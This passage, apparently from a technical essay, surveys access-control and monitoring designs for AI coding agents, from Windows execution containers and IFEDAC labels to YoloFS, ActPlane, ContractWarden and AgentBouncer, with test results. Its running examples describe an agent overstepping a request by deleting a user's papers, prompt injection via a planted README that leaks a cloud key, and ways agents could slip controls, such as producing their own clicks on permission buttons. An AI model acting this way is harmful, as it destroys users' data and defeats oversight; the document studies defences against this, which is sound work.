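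In June 2026, Microsoft introduced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in which a developer lists what an agent may use and Windows enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two forms then due for early preview. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate user account and attributes all its activity to that account. Process isolation restricts a program's files and network access within the user's own environment. Microsoft recommended process isolation for coding agents, because developers need them to respond quickly, and GitHub adopted it for its command-line Copilot.

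MXC became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026). Developers can still choose a form of containment that doesn't give the agent its own account. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), says that support is coming soon for distinguishing an agent's activity from a person's through Entra, the company's identity service.

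Microsoft also offers a way to label an agent's actions without a new account. *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes an agent that stays in the user's session while Windows tags its processes so that administrators can see what it did. The tag could make the records clearer without the trouble over file ownership, but it doesn't by itself stop the agent from opening a file.

### What the new uid can distinguish

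On Linux, running Ana's agent under a separate account makes it easier to distinguish its actions from hers in the records. The audit log shows the agent's uid next to her login identity, files the agent creates are owned by that uid, its commits can use its own name, and Postfix by default sets the sender of its mail to `ana-agent`. An investigator can tell a deletion by the agent from one that Ana typed, even if no record of the parent process remains.

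The permission check can tell them apart too, because the uid is one of the six values it uses. But suppose Ana moves her papers into `/srv/site` so that the agent can put them on the website, and the agent later deletes one. The kernel calculates:

```
allow(1005, {1005, 2100}, 1000, 2100, 2770, 3)

2770 >> 3 = 277      3 AND NOT 277 = 0      allowed
```

The octal numbers are the same whether Ana told the agent to delete that paper or asked it to free disk space and the agent chose to delete the paper. She could deny the agent permission to delete anything in the directory, but that would also stop the deletions she wants.

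The other limit is that the agent can't change Ana's files unless she shares them. Her original request was about disk use, and the compiled programs, data, old mail and papers were all in her home directory, so an agent with uid 1005 couldn't delete the papers, compress the data or archive the mail. For the agent to do the job, she would have to work out in advance which directories were safe to share. A separate account suits a task such as the website much better, because she can easily say where the files are.

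The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much a separate account could help. In 42 percent of the cases with a known location, the harm was outside the project. An account with access only to the project might have prevented much of that harm, including deleted home directories and stolen personal keys, but would have done little in the other cases.

The account can still make losses inside the project easier to repair. While the agent ran under Ana's uid, it could delete any backup she could. Now she can copy `/srv/site` into her home directory every night, and the agent can't change or delete the copies. She should keep several nights' worth, because a single copy might already contain the agent's mistake by the time she notices it.

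## Checks that use more information: sources of influence and later review

A separate account changes one of the six values in the permission check. The kernel still has no information about what the agent has read, what its commands went on to do, or what Ana asked for. Researchers have built several systems that supply some of this.

### A set of principals for each request

Mao and colleagues argue that discretionary access control (DAC) is weak against Trojan horses because it assumes that one principal is responsible for each request, not because owners control their files. When Doe runs Drake's program, either of them may be the source of what it does, but the kernel checks only Doe's rights.

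In 2008 Mao and colleagues published a model that drops this assumption, called Information Flow Enhanced Discretionary Access Control (IFEDAC). The kernel keeps a label for every process and every file, which is the set of parties that may have influenced it. Each ordinary user account is a possible source of influence, and `net` stands for anybody who can send data over the network. Labels change as follows:

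- A new process starts with its parent's label.
- A process that runs a program, reads a file or receives data from another process adds the label of that program, file or process to its own.
- A process that receives network data adds `net`.
- A process that logs in an ordinary user adds that user.
- A new file starts with the label of the process that creates it, and adds the label of every process that later writes to it.

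A process can't remove a source from its own label. Let *L* be the label of a process, and let *R* and *W* be the sets of sources that may read and write a particular file. The kernel normally works out *R* and *W* from the permission bits, so owners go on using `chmod` as before. The test is:

```
allow reading   if and only if   L ⊆ R
allow writing   if and only if   L ⊆ W
```

⊆ means "is a subset of", so every source in the label needs permission. Drake wrote the Trojan horse, so its file has the label {drake}. When Doe runs the program, the label of Doe's process becomes {doe, drake}. Only Doe may read the sensitive file, so *R* is {doe}, and the kernel denies the read because Drake is not in *R*.

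Mao and colleagues built this as a Linux module and tested it against two kinds of attack. They imitated a compromised server by running, as root, a program that gave a remote user a shell. From that shell they tried to install software that hides an intruder, mail out the password file and alter another user's web page. All three attempts worked on ordinary Linux and failed with the module, because the shell's label contained `net`. They also ran a malicious program from an email attachment as root. The program couldn't damage protected files or add itself to the startup script, but the module didn't stop it from sending spam or flooding other machines with traffic.

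The designers chose these few attacks themselves. The module slowed operations by 3 to 19 percent in one set of benchmarks and by 4 to 26 percent in another.

Applying the test strictly would also break ordinary software. A mail program picks up `net` with its first message and then can't write to its own folder, which only its user may change. IFEDAC therefore allows exceptions for individual program files, and the mail program's exception covers just that folder. Attachments can be saved in the user's "Internet directory", which is also open to `net`. If the user later decides to trust a file saved there, they can remove `net` from its label.

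### What the labels would do to an agent

Mao and colleagues were not writing about agents, so what follows is an inference from their rules. Suppose only Ana may read or write `notes.txt` and her cloud key, and her agent starts with the label {ana}:

| Step | Agent's label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a line to `notes.txt` | {ana} | allowed |
| It reads a web page | {ana, net} | allowed |
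| It adds another line to `notes.txt` | {ana, net} | refused |
| It opens `~/.aws/credentials` | {ana, net} | refused |
| It runs `rm notes.txt` | {ana, net} | refused, because `rm` inherits the label |

The uid is 1000 in every row, so ordinary Linux would allow all five. The labels would also stop Drake's `README` from getting the cloud key, because the file came from the network and carries the `net` label, which the agent picks up by reading it.

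The order of the reads matters, though, because if the agent reads the key before `README`, the key is already in its memory when the label changes. IFEDAC has no rule against sending data out, so the agent could still send the key to Drake.

A bigger difficulty is that most coding agents get their model's replies over the network. The agent would carry `net` before its first command and could write to none of Ana's private files. She would need an exception, and each kind has a drawback:

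- IFEDAC can exempt a program from picking up `net`, as it does for a remote login server. This trusts the program to handle whatever arrives without falling under the sender's control, and prompt injection shows that an agent can't be trusted that far.
- An exception for writing to her home directory would let the agent's built-in editing tool change her letters after reading a malicious page. It would be of little use for shell commands, because a process loses its exceptions when it loads a new program.

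Opening only the project directory to both `ana` and `net` looks more promising. The agent could work there whatever it had read, but nowhere else that is private to Ana. This would also restrict programs the agent had written when Ana ran them, which a separate account doesn't do. The agent's files would carry `net`, so when Ana ran the project's test program, her process would pick up `net` too and be unable to open her diary. However, once her editor had opened one of those files, it couldn't save to her private files until she restarted it.

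None of this helps when an agent errs without outside influence. Suppose the agent uses a model on Ana's own machine, reads only files she wrote, and deletes her papers to free disk space. Its label is {ana}, and Ana may delete the papers, so the kernel allows the deletion. Mao and colleagues define integrity as "all updates reflect authorized users' intentions", and they assume that a harmless program with good input does what its user intends. An agent that chooses a bad plan breaks that assumption without changing any label. The kernel's test doesn't use Ana's request, so nobody has to translate the request into permissions, but the system can't enforce the request's limits either.

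### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

The study of 290 reports led Zhong and colleagues to build YoloFS, a filesystem that lets the user judge a command's effects after it has run. A hook in the agent program sends each shell command through YoloFS, so YoloFS can treat the agent's file accesses differently from Ana's even though both are made under her uid.

When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the original alone. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS only records that the path no longer leads to anything. The agent's later commands see these changes. Ana can list the changes and then commit or discard them. YoloFS logs every change in order and commits them by replaying the log on the real filesystem.

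The agent can also undo operations. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each one, and the agent can return to any snapshot, which Zhong and colleagues call "travel". YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps in the log, whereas many storage systems discard everything after the point they return to. Ana can therefore still find out what went wrong, and the agent can go forward again if returning was a mistake.

Reading needs different treatment because it can't be undone. If the agent reads Ana's cloud key, the key becomes part of the model's input and may reach Drake's server a second later. Discarding every change on the laptop doesn't take the key back from Drake, so Ana has to cancel it and get a new one. Discarding those changes also doesn't recall an email the agent has sent or a commit it has pushed to GitHub.

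YoloFS therefore checks permission before an access, using rules attached to paths. A rule can allow access, make a directory read-only, deny access, hide the path, or ask the user. A rule for a file overrides one for its directory. When it has to ask, YoloFS pauses the access and shows Ana the path, the operation and the name of the process. Her answer can apply once or become a rule for a directory. She can also loosen or tighten the rules while the agent is working, whereas Landlock, a Linux feature that some agent sandboxes use, only allows a program's restrictions to be tightened.

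### The tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a code style checker deletes source files. In another, a packaging command's script, three steps down, removes the source directory. After each command, YoloFS gave the agent a summary of the changed files, without hinting that it should look for damage.

Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the style-check task, it remarked that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletions. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other one. Codex asked for permission in all 11 because its sandbox had blocked the commands. Zhong and colleagues expect that most users would grant it, which is plausible, but they didn't test this.

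In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the damage and accepted it. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new directory and deleted the original, and Claude took this to be a normal part of deployment. The user had not yet approved the changes and could still have rejected them.

The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. After a real build, the list of changes might have thousands of entries. The tests involved no people, so they don't show whether a user would notice the three bad changes. Ana can judge a list entry showing that `papers/thesis.tex` was removed much more easily than a shell script, but she may stop reading such lists carefully, as people do with permission prompts.

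YoloFS would not suit her request for disk space well. If the agent chose to delete her papers, it would see the deletion in the summary and find nothing wrong with it, as in the deployment task. The originals would stay on the disk until she committed the changes, so disk use would probably remain at 94 percent and the agent might delete more files. She would then have a long list of deletions to review, but her papers would still exist.

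A further 112 tasks measured how often an agent interrupts its user. Each was a single operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project:

| Setup | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS never prompted for permission to use files inside the project, and usually prompted once for files outside it. The test program always answered "allow" and opted out of repeat prompts where it could, so the figures count interruptions but provide little evidence of whether the prompts would have prevented harm. The figures also depend on treating the project as safe to read. If it contains a file of passwords, Ana has to think to hide it herself.

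### Permission from the user's own gesture

In the systems described so far, the user sets permissions beforehand, answers a question, or reviews the result. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposes making permission part of something the user is already doing. If Ana presses a camera button in a chat program, she wants the program to have a picture, and a separate question would only annoy her.

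In one design, the operating system supplies buttons, called access control gadgets, that programs place in their own windows. Pressing one gives the program permission. A dishonest program might try to cover the button or move it under the pointer, so the kernel activates it only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. The kernel also makes sure that a press comes from the real mouse or keyboard. If the user presses a button to take a single photograph, the program gets the picture but no control of the camera.

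A similar gadget lets the user pick a document and gives the program access to only that document. Android's document picker uses the same idea, as do experimental shells that give a command access to only the files named on its command line.

Ana does the translating here, and she has little chance to get it wrong because she makes the request and grants the permission with one gesture. Roesner and colleagues surveyed 139 people in one study and 186 in another, and concluded that their design fitted users' expectations better than the systems of the time. They also found that only 5 percent of the popular Android applications they examined needed permanent access to resources such as the camera or the user's contacts.

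A coding agent would belong with that 5 percent. Ana types one sentence, and the agent may run 200 commands after she has left the room. She could use a gadget to pick a folder for it, but that works only for the website, not for her request for disk space. The design also depends on programs being unable to produce mouse clicks for one another. Some agents work by producing such clicks, so they could press the button themselves.

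*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting the user's decision instead of relying on the gesture. The study found that a person's decisions about what data an agent may use tend to be consistent within one kind of situation and similar to other people's. A model trained on such decisions predicted 85.1 percent of them correctly, and 94.4 percent of those where it was confident. A system could act on the confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. It would still get about one in 18 of the confident predictions wrong, and the accuracy figures give a needless refusal the same weight as a leaked document.

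### Rules written from the task description

Several systems from 2026 have a language model read the user's request and write permissions for that task alone. *Sapien* (2026) does this once, before the agent starts. The model that writes the policy receives only the task and the tool descriptions, so text planted in a web page can't influence the policy. But *Sapien* applies the policy to tool calls, so the policy, like Claude Code's permission rules, doesn't restrict the programs those calls start.

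Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, put the enforcement in the kernel. They use eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small checked programs into the kernel. A rule to protect Ana's papers, adapted from one of their examples, would look like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "agent"
rule keep-papers:
  block unlink "/home/ana/papers/**" if AGENT
  because "Ana has no other copies."
```

The first line puts a label on any process that runs the agent program, and its child processes inherit the label. If the agent used `rm` or a Python script to delete a paper, the deletion would fail, but Ana could still delete it from her own shell. The agent receives the reason along with the refusal. In one test, leaving out these explanations cut the number of violations that ended well from 86 of 114 to 27, because the agent often didn't work out what to do instead.

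Zheng and colleagues tested task-specific rules on 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks from a safety benchmark. The instructions in these tasks lead towards harm, such as leaking passwords or wiping a system's settings. A model read each task description and wrote prohibitions for that task. Without these rules, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. The rules stopped 78 of these and missed 28, in which the harm was in the wording of a message, in the contents of a file or inside another service. The rules were also triggered in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without them.

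These rules only forbid certain actions, so anything the translator doesn't think of remains allowed. For 58 of the tasks, the description named nothing the kernel could watch for, and the model wrote no rule. It would probably write none for "Reduce disk utilization below 90%" either, since that mentions no file, and the agent could still delete Ana's papers.

In a separate experiment with rules from real coding projects, translations that were too narrow missed violations, and translations that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions. After the translator revised its rules once, using the 28 violations it had failed to handle, the system handled 26 of them correctly. In ordinary use, however, such violations might be discovered only after they had caused damage.

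### A contract that the user confirms

A person can check the translation before it takes effect. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, have the user list the files and directories that matter. For each task, a model proposes one of three settings for every item on the list, and the user makes the final choice:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` blocks access.
- `no_egress` lets the agent use the item, but afterwards the process can't send anything over the network.

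The agent can't start until the kernel has the complete contract. The `no_egress` restriction then spreads much as labels do in IFEDAC. If one process reads a marked file and passes the contents to another through a pipe or an ordinary file, the second process loses its network access too. This covers a case IFEDAC misses, in which an agent reads a secret first and a malicious instruction later. The restriction applies even to connections that were already open.

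Cui and colleagues ran 19 security tests 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. File operations took about 12 to 13 percent longer on a virtual machine and 36 to 62 percent longer on a physical one. The timed programs did little except open and read files, so an agent that spends most of its time waiting for its model would slow down much less.

The tests show that the kernel enforces a given contract, but not that people write good ones. The paper has no user study, and its timings leave out the model's proposal and the user's decision. If Ana forgets to list `papers`, or accepts `allow` for it without thinking, the kernel will let the agent delete it.

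A mistake in the other direction could be just as annoying. Suppose she marks a directory of notes `no_egress` and the agent program runs under the contract. Once the agent reads a note, it can no longer reach a language model on the provider's computers, so the session ends. A running task can't lift the restriction, and Cui and colleagues leave finding a trusted way to do so to future work.

### Judging each system call against the request

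*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks system calls while the task runs, instead of writing a policy for the whole task in advance. The kernel pauses system calls from the agent's tools, and AgentBouncer decides whether to allow each one. It uses a fixed list for common cases, such as running a standard program. For the rest, a language model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's explanation for it and the system call itself. The model judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses anything unsafe, and the less necessary an operation seems, the surer the model has to be that it is safe.

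AgentBouncer can therefore allow an operation for one task and refuse it for another. An agent may add a line to `~/.bashrc`, which the shell reads when it starts, if the user asked for a change to the shell's search path. If the task is to update a `README`, AgentBouncer should refuse that edit to `~/.bashrc`.

The check now takes the request as an input, so its result can differ between a deletion that Ana ordered and one that the agent chose to free disk space. The model still has to estimate what she would say about deleting papers she never mentioned. It can determine that deleting `thesis.tex` would free space, but the system call doesn't show whether she has another copy.

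Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks on an agent that was fixing real software faults. The attacks came through text in the task description, malicious tools, planted scripts and altered repositories. Without protection, 99.41 percent of the attacks succeeded. AgentBouncer reduced that to 10.59 percent, or 36 attacks. The agent solved about as many ordinary tasks as before, and only 0.25 percent of harmless tool calls failed. The checks added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task. This is a strong result against attackers, but the experiment did not include cases where an agent with honest inputs chose a destructive plan.

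In such a case, it could matter that AgentBouncer's model receives the agent's explanations, which Anthropic withholds from its own classifier. It could also matter that AgentBouncer reuses decisions to save time, and that its model can extend an approval to a whole directory. If the model lets the agent write a compressed file in `papers` and extends the approval to everything in that directory, later deletions there count as the same kind of access and go ahead without another judgement. The model's instructions are to extend an approval only when everything in the directory is equally safe, so protecting the papers depends on the model judging that they don't meet that condition.

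Other evidence suggests that models often read too much permission into a request. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers of three widely used coding agents. Given the users' original requests, the checkers approved between 54 and 93 percent of actions that went beyond those requests. In one example, the checker approved an agent's proposal to delete another user's files. The paper attributes the checkers' difficulty partly to requests that state a goal without listing what the agent may do.

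Users therefore need a way to correct a bad translation when they notice one. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Most of the five commercial agents it examined allowed this, though their main alternative to constant prompts was an AI check that users couldn't always control.
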